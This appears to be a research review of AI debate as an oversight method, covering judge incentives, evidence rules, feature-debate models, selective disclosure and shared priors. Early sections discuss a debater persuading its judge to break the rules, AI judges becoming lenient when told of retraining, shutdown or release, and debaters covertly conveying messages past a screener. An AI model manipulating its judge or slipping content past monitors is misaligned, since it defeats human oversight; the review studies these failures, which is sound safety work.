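The most effective fix is to let the judge choose only between yes and no, or from a short list, which prevents Bob from carrying out his plan. A judge could still pick the wrong answer for the sake of its consequences, but Collman thinks that this fix removes the problem in practice. The drawback, much like the one Yagudin pointed out for yes-or-no questions, is that many questions have no known list of possible answers. Most debate experiments give the judge two fixed answers, so they were unlikely to reveal the problem even if it is real.

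Collman also expects less trouble when the judge sees only a small part of the argument, because the judge may then read the conclusion that the rules should be broken but not the reasons for it. But with free-form answers and highly capable debaters, he thinks reliable answers seem to require a non-human judge, and he does not know how to build one.

Current AI judges are not reliably impartial either. GPT-4o ignored the sympathetic defendant, but Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Over Content* that a verdict's stated consequences influence other models. They asked three models to label responses as safe or unsafe, outside any debate. Some prompts added that a low score would lead to the assessed model's retraining or shutdown, or that a high score would lead to its release to millions of users. Each of these messages lowered the share of subtly harmful responses from one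 benchmark that the judges labeled "unsafe", by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points across all three judges. On a second benchmark, the effect was weaker and sometimes reversed.

The largest drop came when a judge read that high scores would lead to wide release. Concern about consequences should have made the judge stricter, so Gupta and colleagues suspect that training has made these models habitually lenient. The judges still failed to rule on the question alone, but not in the way Collman predicted.

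### Judges with the right incentives

Marius Hobbhahn raised more ordinary worries about human judges in a critique of debate written for a course project. Most of the assumptions he questioned concern what a judge can understand, but two are about motives. The first is that judges are well-intentioned. A judge who just wants to finish may accept an argument without checking that it is convincing. A judge in a group may hide their confusion to avoid looking ignorant, or avoid an answer that is socially unacceptable. Hobbhahn thought that a debater who argued in 2020 that Covid might have come from a laboratory would have lost by default in many social groups.

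The second assumption is that judges are impartial. People want money and status, and they are loyal to parties and ideologies. Hobbhahn expected these motives to matter most when the truth makes no difference to the judge but one of the answers would benefit the judge financially or help the judge's party. Many of these motives are unconscious, so experiments that exclude them are hard to design.

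Rohin Shah agreed that designers should watch for such problems but did not expect them to be very hard to solve. He sees debate as a way for developers to check that an AI system does what they want, and developers have an obvious interest in getting this right. Settling public controversies would be a different use of debate. He asked for a concrete story in which a company gets bad feedback because its judges are partial.

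Hobbhahn suggested that a system might say things that suit the judge but not the judge's manager, or that a company's leaders might have different ideals from its safety team. Shah replied that if the leaders want to be deceived, technical work will not help, and the company needs better leaders. Hobbhahn largely agreed, calling both worries "mostly irrelevant" to AI safety, though he could still imagine human biases distorting some results.

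Shah's reply is convincing about laziness and private gain, at least if the company chooses its judges carefully. But the method still requires good judges. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, includes "good human input" in its short list of what debate needs.

But the reply does not answer Collman's argument, because his judge has no private interest and wants what the developers want. A researcher who cares deeply about AI safety may even be easier than a bored contractor to win over with a plan to reduce extinction risk. Shah could say that such a researcher also knows how much depends on a clean training signal, but Collman has already considered that argument and thinks it succeeds only when Bob's offer is modest. Debate needs judges who can set their good intentions aside while they rule, and choosing people for their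 good intentions does not ensure this.

### What courts keep from a jury

Courts have long asked people to decide on the facts alone. In a US trial, the jury usually decides the facts and the judge decides questions of law, including what the jury may hear. A judge in an AI debate has the jury's job, and the debate protocol has to set the rules, including what the judge may hear.

Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Relevant evidence is normally admissible, but there are many exceptions, often because jurors are fallible. A court may exclude evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by the danger that it will prejudice, confuse or mislead the jury, or waste time. Under one of the narrower rules, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence by showing that the defendant had liability insurance,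 partly because jurors might award damages just because an insurer would pay.

The requirement of relevance would carry over most easily. Neither Bob's plan nor a threat to the judge makes it more likely that 2 + 2 is 4 or 5. However, Bob offers the plan as his answer, so the rule has to cover answers as well as evidence. A criminal court restricts answers by asking the jury for a verdict of guilty or not guilty, much as Collman's restriction does. Even then, juries that think a law is unjust sometimes acquit people they believe are guilty. Relevance is also harder to apply when the question is what someone should do, because a warning about consequences may be both good evidence and a threat.

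The rule against hearsay could carry over too. It generally bars using statements made outside court to prove that what was said is true, largely because the other side cannot question the speaker. A debate judge could give little weight to claims that the opponent has no chance to cross-examine. Other rules have no obvious use in debate. Lawyer-client privilege, for instance, protects the relationship between lawyer and client, even when this keeps relevant evidence from the court.

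Designers could train debaters to avoid forbidden arguments, or have a screener remove them before the judge sees them. But the screener has to read the arguments, so Bob can make his offer to the screener instead. Collman says the same about any extra layer of oversight, because Bob would then need an argument that persuades both the judge and the overseer. Persuading both should at least be harder, particularly if the screener sees one statement at a time. A screener would not catch everything, though. Holland, Zhu and Xue show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater can argue honestly for a correct verdict and still use its choice of arguments to convey something else.

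The rules of evidence also reflect lawmakers' beliefs about what misleads human jurors, and some of those beliefs may be wrong. AI judges have weaknesses of their own, such as the preference for length that Kenton and colleagues found. Designers would have to test which kinds of argument mislead their particular judge.

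## A judge who reasons by Bayes' rule

Kovařík and Carey studied how well debate would work with an honest, impartial judge who never miscalculates a probability. In the simple model they used, which they call feature debate, the debaters cannot lie, but the debate can still end in the worst possible answer.

### The model

In feature debate, a world is a list of features w = (w₁, w₂, w₃, …), each a number from 0 to 1. A feature that stands for a yes-or-no fact is either 0 or 1. Both debaters can see the whole list. The judge has only a prior over the possible worlds, which Kovařík and Carey mostly assume is correct.

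A question is a function f that gives the true answer f(w) in each world, again as a number from 0 to 1. If the question is whether a machine works, f(w) might be 1 when all its parts are sound and 0 otherwise. Alice and Bob state their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time. They then take turns revealing one feature at a time, starting with a debater chosen at random. The judge has patience for 2N features, N from each debater. Kovařík and Carey exclude lying because the opponent could point out a lie and the judge can check one feature per debate, so lying would not help a debater.

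At the end, the judge calculates the posterior mean f̂, which is the average of f over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely they are. For a yes-or-no question, this is just the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's payoff is

|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and Bob's is the same number with the opposite sign. If Alice says 0.8, Bob says 0.3 and the judge ends at 0.7, Alice gets 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the true answer f(w) does not appear in the formula at all.

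### Which answers are optimal

The debater with the higher answer wants to push the judge's belief up, and the other wants to push it down. Speaking second helps because the second speaker can respond to everything. Suppose both debaters play perfectly. Let *low* be the judge's final belief if the debater pushing down speaks second, and let *high* be the final belief if the debater pushing up speaks second. The optimal answers are exactly those between *low* and *high* (Kovařík and Carey, Lemma 8).

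Suppose *low* is 0.4 and *high* is 0.6, and Alice answers 0.5. If Bob answers 0.8 and speaks second, the judge ends at 0.6, which is still closer to Alice's answer, and he loses 0.1. If he speaks first, the judge ends at 0.4 and he loses 0.3. If he answers 0.6 instead, he gains 0.1 when he speaks second and loses 0.1 when he speaks first, so he breaks even.

The debaters should therefore predict the judge's final answer, whether or not it is true. In the worst case, the debate's error is the distance from the true answer to *low* or *high*, whichever is farther.

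### One feature too many

Kovařík and Carey show in Proposition 9 that if the answer depends on at most N features, a debate of N rounds reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of those features without help. *Low* and *high* then both equal the truth, and no other answer is optimal.

Proposition 10 shows that one more relevant feature can ruin this. Suppose a machine works only if all ten of its parts are sound. They are all sound, but the judge's prior treats each part as a separate coin toss, so the judge starts by giving the machine a 1 in 1,024 chance of working. The debate has four rounds. Alice says that the machine works and reveals four sound parts. Bob says that it doesn't and reveals only irrelevant features, such as the colour of the casing. Six parts are still unknown, so the judge's posterior is (1/2)⁶ = 1/64. Alice's payoff is 1/64 − 63/64, or about −0.97,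 although she was right and revealed as many sound parts as the four rounds allowed.

If the debaters could choose their answers freely, both would say 1/64, because they could not move the judge to any other answer, whichever of them spoke first.

If one part had been broken, Bob could have settled the question in one turn, but Alice needs ten. After nine rounds, the judge would put the probability that all ten parts work at only 1/2. The error can be larger if features can take any value from 0 to 1 and the question is whether ten of them are all exactly 1. The judge's prior then assigns zero probability to an unseen feature being exactly 1, so after nine rounds the posterior is still zero and the error is 1.

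Alice would do much better if she could say "all ten parts are sound" and challenge Bob to name a broken one. The debaters in the prime-counting example make this kind of claim, but feature debate does not allow it. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims are critical to the success of real debates.

### A lamp with ten switches

Other questions leave the judge undecided until the end. Suppose a lamp has ten switches, each of which reverses it, and the lamp is on if an odd number of switches are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge learns nothing from seeing nine of them, because the tenth could still make the number odd or even. Unless one debater can reveal all ten switches alone, the other can keep the judge's probability that the lamp is on at 1/2 by holding one back. The only optimal answer is then 1/2, which is off by 1/2 whether the lamp is on or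 not.

The judge can also be confident and wrong. Suppose each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but in fact all ten are up. At first the judge is 91% sure that the lamp is off. After seeing one raised switch, the judge expects the rest to be down and is 92% sure that the lamp is on. A second raised switch makes the judge about 93% sure that it is off again. Each update is correct, but in a four-round debate the last speaker can decide the verdict by choosing whether to reveal another raised switch or something irrelevant.

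Kovařík and Carey suggest looking for this last-mover advantage in practice. If swapping the order of the debaters greatly changes their payoffs, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. The error is at least half the distance between *low* and *high*. But a debate can still fail badly when the order makes no difference, as in the debate about the machine. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports an advantage for the second speaker in debates between language models, but the questions were subjective, so this result cannot show how often the advantage leads to wrong answers.

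### Stalling

A debater can also win by raising problems that have a solution. Suppose Alice has nearly shown that Bali is the better holiday, and Bob reveals that the airline has gone bankrupt. This is true, but it was so unlikely that the judge had not considered it. The judge's estimate falls to zero until Alice reveals that another airline is honouring the tickets, which is also true and was equally unlikely. The judge is now back where he was before Bob spoke, but Alice has used a turn to answer Bob.

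Kovařík and Carey build this into a question by adding pairs of features, each made up of an improbable problem and its improbable fix. With enough pairs, Bob can use up the whole debate. He can do it faster if a single problem needs several fixes, because Alice then needs several turns to answer one of his. If he speaks last, he can raise a problem that Alice has no chance to answer.

Kovařík and Carey's judge never loses track of the debate, so a confused judge can't explain why debaters in their model are evasive. That might have explained the similar evasiveness of dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments.

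### Evidence that adds up

Debate does better when the arguments are separate pros and cons. For a claim C and evidence E, dividing Bayes' rule for C by Bayes' rule for "not C" gives

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The left side is the odds of C after seeing the evidence, and the first factor on the right is the odds before. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

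log-odds after = log-odds before + log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

The last term is the strength of the evidence, which is positive if the evidence supports C and negative if it counts against it. The judge in the holiday debate thought the passport notice was four times as likely if the passport would arrive in time as if it would not, so its strength is log 4, or about 1.4. If the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether C is true, their strengths add up. Reports from two newspapers that repeat the same rumour are not independent, so adding their strengths would count the rumour twice.

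Each debater should now reveal the strongest evidence on their own side, whatever the other does. The order of speaking no longer matters, *low* and *high* are the same, and there is one optimal answer.

The judge's answer may still be wrong if the debate is too short. Suppose the judge starts at even odds (a log-odds of 0). Alice has three pieces of evidence for C, of strength 2, 1 and 0.5, and Bob has three pieces against it, each of strength 1.5.

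| Rounds | Total for C | Total against C | Log-odds | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 | 0.27 |

In the model, the true answer is the probability supported by all the evidence. The judge has seen all of it after three rounds, so the true answer is 0.27. A one-round debate would have favoured C, because Alice has the best single argument, even though Bob has the better case overall.

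The judge can at least tell how far off the verdict might be. If both debaters present their strongest evidence first, each later piece can be no stronger than the one before it. Once they reach evidence of strength 0.1, for example, three more rounds can add at most 0.3 to either side. If that is too little to change the winner, the judge can stop the debate early.

Kovařík and Carey found a similar guarantee for questions where most features matter very little. Suppose changing the first feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the second by at most 1/4, the third by at most 1/8, and so on, and each turn reveals one binary digit of one feature. Then either debater can bring the judge within 0.11 of the truth in 15 rounds and within 0.006 in 55, without fully revealing any feature.

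### Evidence that somebody has chosen

In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey mention that their judge treats the arguments as if nobody had selected them. The judge learns that four parts are sound and updates as though someone had picked four parts at random. But Alice picked them because they were sound. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of sound and broken parts, 848 include at least four sound ones, so she could have shown four in any of these. Only one of the 848 is a working machine. If Alice always shows four sound parts when she can, and her choice of which four gives no further information, the correct posterior probability that the machine works, given her evidence, is 1/848 rather than 1/64.

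This looks even worse for Alice, but Bob also chose what to show. He wanted to prove that the machine was broken and could see every part, but he talked about the casing. A judge who is certain that Bob would have shown any broken part must conclude that all ten parts are sound, so Alice wins.

The judge has to be very sure of Bob, though. If Bob would miss his chance in one out of a hundred debates in which some part is broken, the probability that the machine works is only about 11%. If he would miss it in one out of a thousand, the probability is 54%. A sceptical judge can avoid the naive judge's large error on this question only by knowing a lot about Bob.

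Economists have long studied such judges, usually in models where interested parties can withhold evidence but not fake it. In Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect any information that a salesman withholds to be bad for his product. Suppose a salesman can prove the quality of his product, which is a whole number from 1 to 10. If it is 10, he will prove it. A buyer who hears nothing then knows that it is at most 9, so a salesman with a 9 will prove that too. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only a salesman with a 1 has nothing to gain from disclosure.

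This works with a single salesman and no opponent. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision-maker also needs competition between the parties. A decision-maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences may not need it. For one who lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is generally not enough, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for either.

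This is encouraging for debate, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 9, for example, a judge who ignores how debaters select what to reveal still finds the truth if either debater can reveal everything that matters. When the number of turns is limited, the judge needs to take that selection into account.

An opponent can also make a sceptical judge more effective. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as the parties. Hearing the parties is strictly better because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof. In the debate about the machine, the burden should be on Bob, who needs to produce only one broken part.

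### What the judge must know about the debaters

The buyer's reasoning fails if the salesman may have nothing to show. Suppose Alice has a test result with probability 80%. The result is good or bad with equal chance, and would move a reader who started at 50% to 70% or to 30%. If it is good she shows it, and if it is bad she says she has none. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for what the judge should then believe:

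belief after silence = P(no result | silence) × prior + P(hidden result | silence) × average belief given a hidden result

Alice is silent in 60% of cases. She has no result in a third of these and is hiding a bad one in the rest. The judge's belief should fall to 1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 30%, or about 37%. If Alice had a result only 20% of the time, the belief should fall only to about 48%. So the judge needs to know how likely she is to have evidence and which results she would hide.

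Even a judge who knows this will be unfair to some debaters. If Alice has no result, the right belief is still 50%, but she cannot prove that she has nothing. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) finds the same problem in large datasets. Suppose a company runs 100 trials and 50 succeed. It can drop 25 of the failures and submit 75 trials with a success rate of two thirds. A judge who knows that there were 100 trials will notice that some are missing, and in Gao's model no attempt to mislead such a judge succeeds. A judge who doesn't know cannot distinguish this company from one that ran 75 trials and reported them all, and so has to treat them alike. This helps the company with more data and worse results at the expense of the honest one.

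*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) uses the term "naive belief" for what someone would think if nothing had been withheld. In its model, an expert runs one public experiment and may then run more in private and hide the results. If everyone knows that the expert can run at most three more, the expert can prove that nothing is hidden by running three uninformative experiments and publishing them all. If the limit is uncertain enough, this no longer works, and an expert who could gain by hiding results loses credibility. A debater that can search millions of documents for a favourable fact is in much the same position, because the judge doesn't know how many unfavourable ones it passed over.

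Adding an opponent does not always solve this. Kartik and colleagues show that if disclosing evidence is costly, a judge can be worse off with two opposed parties than with one. Suppose Alice has mildly favourable evidence. If she stays silent, the judge will think less of her case than it deserves. But if Bob is also going to speak, she expects his evidence to correct the judge's belief somewhat, on average, so she has less reason to disclose. Bob reasons the same way about her, and both disclose less. If hiding evidence is costly instead, for example because they might be caught and fined, each discloses more when the other is present, and the judge always gains from the second party. A debate in which turns are scarce seems closer to the first case, although a lost turn is not quite the fixed cost in their model. Penalties for hiding relevant evidence would move it towards the second.

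### Rules for reading a reply

Limited turns also affect what a reply means. Glazer and Rubinstein (2000), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked students to imagine a debate about which of two television channels is better. An expert has written a report for each weekday, naming that day's better channel. The opponent quotes Tuesday's report, and the student has favourable reports for Wednesday and Thursday but may quote only one. The two reports are equally good evidence, but 69% of the students thought Wednesday's was the better reply. Quoting Thursday's might suggest that Wednesday's was unfavourable.

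In the model, each of the five reports is equally likely to favour either side, and the side with at least three deserves to win. Alice quotes one report and Bob replies with one. In 30 of the 32 possible cases, a judge who takes the reports literally sees one on each side and gives each side a 50% chance of being the one that deserves to win. If the judge guesses in those cases, about 15 of the verdicts will be wrong.

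Glazer and Rubinstein show in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that the best possible rule makes only three mistakes. The rule specifies which replies are good enough. For example, if Alice quotes Monday, Bob must answer with Tuesday. If he answers with Wednesday, the judge infers that Tuesday's report favours Alice. She then has Monday and Tuesday, Bob has Wednesday, and Alice has the majority in three of the four remaining cases. The rule can look inconsistent because Alice also wins if she quotes Wednesday and Bob replies with Monday, even though the two reports count equally.

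In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) apply a similar idea to a larger problem, partly with AI debate in mind. A politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must present four supporting examples. One has 32 to choose from and the other has 8, but both can find four, so the politician learns nothing from the examples alone.

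The politician can choose some combinations of four examples at random and announce in advance that these will count for more. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 combinations, and the one with 8 can make only 70. If the politician favours about one combination in 220, the economist with 32 examples will have around 160 favoured ones and the other will usually have none. If both present a favoured combination, a table drawn up at random beforehand decides who wins, and the economist with more choices can nearly always find a winning entry. With this method, the politician picks the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time.

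But the politician must know roughly how the evidence might be divided, and must stick to the announced rule. Each economist must know what examples the other could present. If they don't, the politician can rank all the combinations at random and let the highest one win, which gives the wrong verdict about 0.2% of the time in this example. Deciding whether a flawless rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for every large problem. Even in this small example, the politician would have to mark up about 129 million entries.

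A judge may not need to promise to follow such a rule if the debaters already expect it. Glazer and Rubinstein show that a judge who knows how the debaters choose their television reports, and reasons by Bayes' rule, can reach the same verdicts as under their best rule. But they also describe another equilibrium of the same debate, in which Alice quotes her first favourable report of the week and Bob replies with the next report that favours him. If Monday and Tuesday favour Alice and the rest favour Bob, she quotes Monday and he quotes Wednesday. The judge correctly infers that Tuesday favours Alice, counts two reports against one, and wrongly rules for her. The judge is wrong in seven of the 32 possible cases in this equilibrium, compared with three under the best rule.

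The judge updates correctly in both equilibria, and even takes into account that the debaters select what to reveal. Correct updating is not enough for correct verdicts, which also depend on how many turns the debaters have and how they make that selection. To learn from what the debaters leave out, a judge has to know their habits, which training keeps changing.

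## Whether judge and debaters must share a prior

In the debate about the ten-part machine, the judge gave each part a 50% chance of being sound. Suppose another judge gives each part a 90% chance, and nothing else changes. This judge's probability that the machine works starts at 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and rises to 0.9⁶, or about 53%, after Alice reveals four sound parts. Alice's payoff is 0.53 − 0.47 = 0.06, so she narrowly wins. The first judge saw the same four parts, ended at 1/64 and ruled for Bob. Both judges were honest and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

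A judge who gives each part 89% would end at 49.7% and also rule for Bob. Alice's payoff would barely change, from 0.06 to −0.01, so small errors in the prior distort a training signal based on payoffs less than one based only on who won. Larger differences in the prior change how long the debate has to be. The judge who starts at 90% favours Alice after four sound parts, while the sceptical judge needs all ten.

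### What a shared prior could mean

The requirement that judge and debaters share a prior could mean that the judge's prior matches the world, that it matches the debaters' priors, or just that the debaters know what it is.

Kovařík and Carey require the judge's prior to match the world. To model a biased judge, they suggest calculating the payoffs from a different prior. They warn that failures that occur only in the worst case with an unbiased judge might become normal with a biased one. In the machine example, if each part really has a 50% chance of being sound, all ten are sound in only one machine out of 1,024, so the sceptical judge is almost never wrong. But if each part has a 90% chance of being sound, all ten are sound in 35% of machines, and the sceptical judge gets every one of these wrong in a four-round debate.

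Yet a false prior can also give the right verdicts. The trusting judge is right about every machine even if each part is actually as likely to be broken as sound, because Bob can reveal a broken part whenever there is one. Trusting the parts here has the same effect as putting the burden of proof on Bob. But the same trust can lead to the wrong verdict about a machine that works if any one of its ten parts is sound. If all ten are broken, Bob has time to reveal only four, and the judge remains almost certain that one of the other six is sound. So the best prior for judging a short debate depends partly on which side has the longer proof.

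Whether the judge's prior matches the debaters' matters less in this model. The debaters can see every part, so they don't need a prior. If they were uncertain too, their priors would affect what they believed, but their payoffs would still depend on what the judge believed. Even if all three shared a prior, it could be false.

The debaters do need to know the judge's prior, or they cannot predict what the judge will conclude. Suppose both can choose their answers freely. Alice expects the sceptical judge and says 1/64, while Bob knows the judge is trusting and says 0.53. Bob wins by a wide margin, though the true answer is 1. Debaters would learn the judge's prior from the verdicts during training, but a debater who knows where that prior is wrong can also exploit the error.

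### Aumann's agreement theorem

The best-known result about shared priors concerns two people who want to know the truth. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that they cannot "agree to disagree" if they start from the same prior and reason by Bayes' rule. Even if they have seen different evidence since, they must give a claim the same probability when their probabilities for it are common knowledge. This means that both people know the two probabilities, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

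Neither person has to know what evidence the other has seen. Later economists described a conversation that leads to this state, in which Alice and Bob take turns announcing their current probabilities. Suppose a machine has two parts and works only if both are sound. Alice has inspected one part and Bob the other, and each part had an even chance of being sound. Alice says there is a 50% chance that the machine works. She would have said 0% if her part were broken, so Bob now knows that it is sound. His is sound too, so he says 100%, and Alice agrees, although neither has mentioned the parts they inspected.

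The common prior lets Bob interpret Alice's numbers. If she says that the chance of rain is 30%, he should become more confident of rain if she started at 10%, and less confident if she started at 60%. Without a common prior, the theorem also fails in a trivial way: two people with different priors and no evidence can tell each other their probabilities indefinitely without either changing their estimate.

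*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) relays an argument from the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson for why two people would have the same prior. If Alice and Bob's beliefs differ because they had different teachers, then they had the same prior before they met those teachers, and their later experiences count as evidence. If we keep tracing their differences back this way, only their genes are left, and Alice may wonder why she should trust an opinion that she would not hold if she had been born with Bob's genes. The argument gives rational people a reason to doubt their own priors, but it does not show that a human judge and a trained AI system actually start from the same one.

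### How much they have to say

Aaronson first suspected that real people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long. He proved the opposite. Suppose Alice and Bob want to estimate a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a probability. They count as agreeing if their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, as judged by their common prior. Announcing their estimates in turn gets them there in at most

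1 / (δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. Aaronson told The Philosophical Muser, in *An Evening With The Philosophical Muser #9*, that two people who want to be within 0.1 of each other at least 90% of the time need at most a thousand messages, and probably far fewer in practice.

The proof tracks the average square of each estimate over all the situations the prior allows. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and updates, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared gap between the two. If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the average square rises by more than δε². It can never exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times. A similar bound, with a larger constant, holds if Alice and Bob say only whether their estimates are higher than, lower than or about the same as that of an imaginary listener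 who has heard the whole conversation.

These conversations are very different from ordinary arguments. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, since he will take into account everything her number implies. In an ordinary argument, people would expect him to move only a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%. Alice also can't predict whether her own estimate will rise or fall, because if she could, she should have changed it already.

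However, the theorem guarantees only that Alice and Bob will agree with each other. Aaronson says it seems hard to prove anything if their common prior is wrong, because the truth may lie among possibilities that both consider vanishingly unlikely. His method for people with limited computing power is also far too slow to use.

Even with a correct prior, the judge and debaters may agree on a useless answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that amounts to a lamp that is on if exactly one of its two switches is up. Alice sees one switch, Bob sees the other, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Both immediately agree that there is a 50% chance the lamp is on, though together they have enough information to know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) leaves open when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.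 Collina and colleagues prove that the agreed estimate is at least as accurate, on average, as the best linear formula that uses both people's information, but for the lamp that formula also gives 50%.

### Debaters who want to win

Both theorems assume that people announce what they actually believe. Aaronson lists several ways real people can fall short of this, such as arguing like high-school debaters, "out of sport rather than a desire for truth". A debater in AI debate has a stronger reason to misstate its beliefs, because its reward depends on the verdict. If Alice has to defend the claim that the machine works, she will say "100%" whether her part is sound or broken, so the judge learns nothing from the number. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debaters don't disagree even in private, since both can see the whole machine. Only the judge has to be brought to the truth, and the judge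 usually announces nothing until the end.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AI advisers, none of which wants quite what she wants. Each adviser commits in advance to a way of conversing, and the user knows what each has chosen. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the advisers' goals comes close to her own. For example, a doctor might consult medical AI systems from several drug companies, each of which prefers good treatment but also favours its own company's drugs. These biases cancel out, so the average of the systems' goals is the doctor's goal. If a single perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best decision, she does equally well in every equilibrium among the biased advisers.

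This result still relies on a known prior over the state of the world and what each party sees. It also seems not to cover debaters who care only about winning. Write *a* for the verdict and *y* for the truth. The condition is that

w₁U₁(a, y) + w₂U₂(a, y) + c

stays close to the judge's utility, where U₁ and U₂ are the debaters' utilities, the weights w₁ and w₂ are not negative, and c is a constant. A debater who only wants to win gets the same utility from a favourable verdict whether it is true or false, so no such mixture depends on *y*. The judge's utility does depend on it, being 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The mixture is therefore always off by at least 1/2 somewhere. The drug companies' systems escape this problem because they also care about the patient.

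### Agreement from different priors

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi (2026) examines what agreement requires without a common prior. N agents, some human and some AI, each start with their own prior and have to agree on M quantities. Any two agents' estimates must end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ, whichever of the two priors is used to calculate that probability. The prior distance ν measures how far apart the priors are. For two agents with one prior each, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to every possible state. If one gives a part a 90% chance of being sound and the other gives it 50%, the distance is 0.4 for "sound" plus 0.4 for "broken", or 0.8.

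Nayebi's agents still meet demanding conditions. They update by Bayes' rule, report their expectations sincerely, and know what each of the others could learn in every possible state. Agents who don't cooperate may never agree, but an earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), explains that the human has every reason to cooperate because the AI system is trying to match what the human already prefers.

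Under these conditions, two agents can agree on one quantity after a number of messages of the order of

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states. They first exchange estimates until some single prior could account for both their current beliefs, and then use Aaronson's method as if they had started from that prior. The term D is what they pay for starting apart. A machine with ten parts has 1,024 possible states and one with twenty has about a million, whereas Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the number of states at all.

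This is only an upper limit, and it is harder to show that different priors must require much more communication. Nayebi's most general lower bound is that some problems require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, whatever method the agents use. But the problem in the proof has a common prior, so the bound doesn't show any effect of different priors. A second bound, for methods that don't leave the agents' beliefs much further apart than they began, replaces log(1/ε) with ν + log(1/ε). Since ν is at most 1 in this result, that adds little. Only a third bound comes near the upper limit, with Dν + log(1/ε). It applies when each bit of a message can change the odds only by a limited factor and the agents construct a common prior in a particular way. Within that class of methods, different priors do require much more communication if there are many possible states.

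A small difference between priors can also be hard to find. Nayebi shows that, in a family of methods where agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling, two agents may need about 1/ν samples before they can start. If a judge and a debater disagree only about something that happens once in a million cases, they may have to look at about a million cases to notice.

Nayebi's comparison of earlier methods lists debate among those that need no common prior. It describes debate as two AI systems having to agree exactly, with this requirement replacing the judge. That fits the complexity theory argument, where the judge can test whether 15 is prime without a prior. It fits much less well when the judge has to weigh evidence, as with the machine. Nayebi also says that debate relies on a correct and unbiased human judge, so in that case the judge must supply most of what a common prior was supposed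 to provide.

### A track record instead of a prior

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition on the accuracy of past statements. A doctor and a predictive model have different information about each patient. Every day they take turns stating a probability, for example that the patient will recover, until their probabilities are within ε of each other. They then find out what happened.

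The condition is a form of calibration. On the days when the doctor predicted 40% in one round and the model predicted 70% in the next, for example, the patient must have recovered 70% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and every round, and for the doctor's replies to the model. If both meet this condition over enough days, they agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, the same bound as Aaronson's. On those days their final predictions are also more accurate than either one's first prediction. Collina and colleagues show that people who reason by Bayes' rule from a correct prior also meet the condition in the long run, so Aaronson's theorem is a special case of theirs.

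Calibration is a more realistic demand than a common prior, because an algorithm can meet it. Collina and colleagues give one that starts from any predictive model and keeps its later statements approximately calibrated, whoever the other party is. But the theorem about quick agreement requires both sides to be calibrated, so it doesn't cover a debater who says "100%" in every debate and is right in half of them.

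A judge could still use the algorithm alone. Over many debates, the judge would learn that Alice's "100%" means about 50%, without anyone having to know her prior. But somebody has to reveal the right answer after each debate. This is possible for forecasts and for questions with known answers, but people want debate mainly for questions they cannot check. A judge's record on checkable questions is useful for the others only if the two kinds are similar enough.

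### Writing the human prior down

In these methods, each side keeps its own beliefs and the two sides talk. In 2020, Paul Christiano proposed something like the opposite, an approach called learning the prior. It puts human beliefs in a form people can read, then uses machine learning to work out what follows from those beliefs and the data.

He starts from a worry about ordinary machine learning. Suppose we have forecasting questions from the last few years, with their outcomes, and want to answer questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a neural network on the old questions and apply it to the new ones. This also relies on a prior, but a strange one that depends on details such as how the training algorithm searches for a solution. The network may therefore answer new kinds of questions differently from a person who had learned the same lessons from the past.

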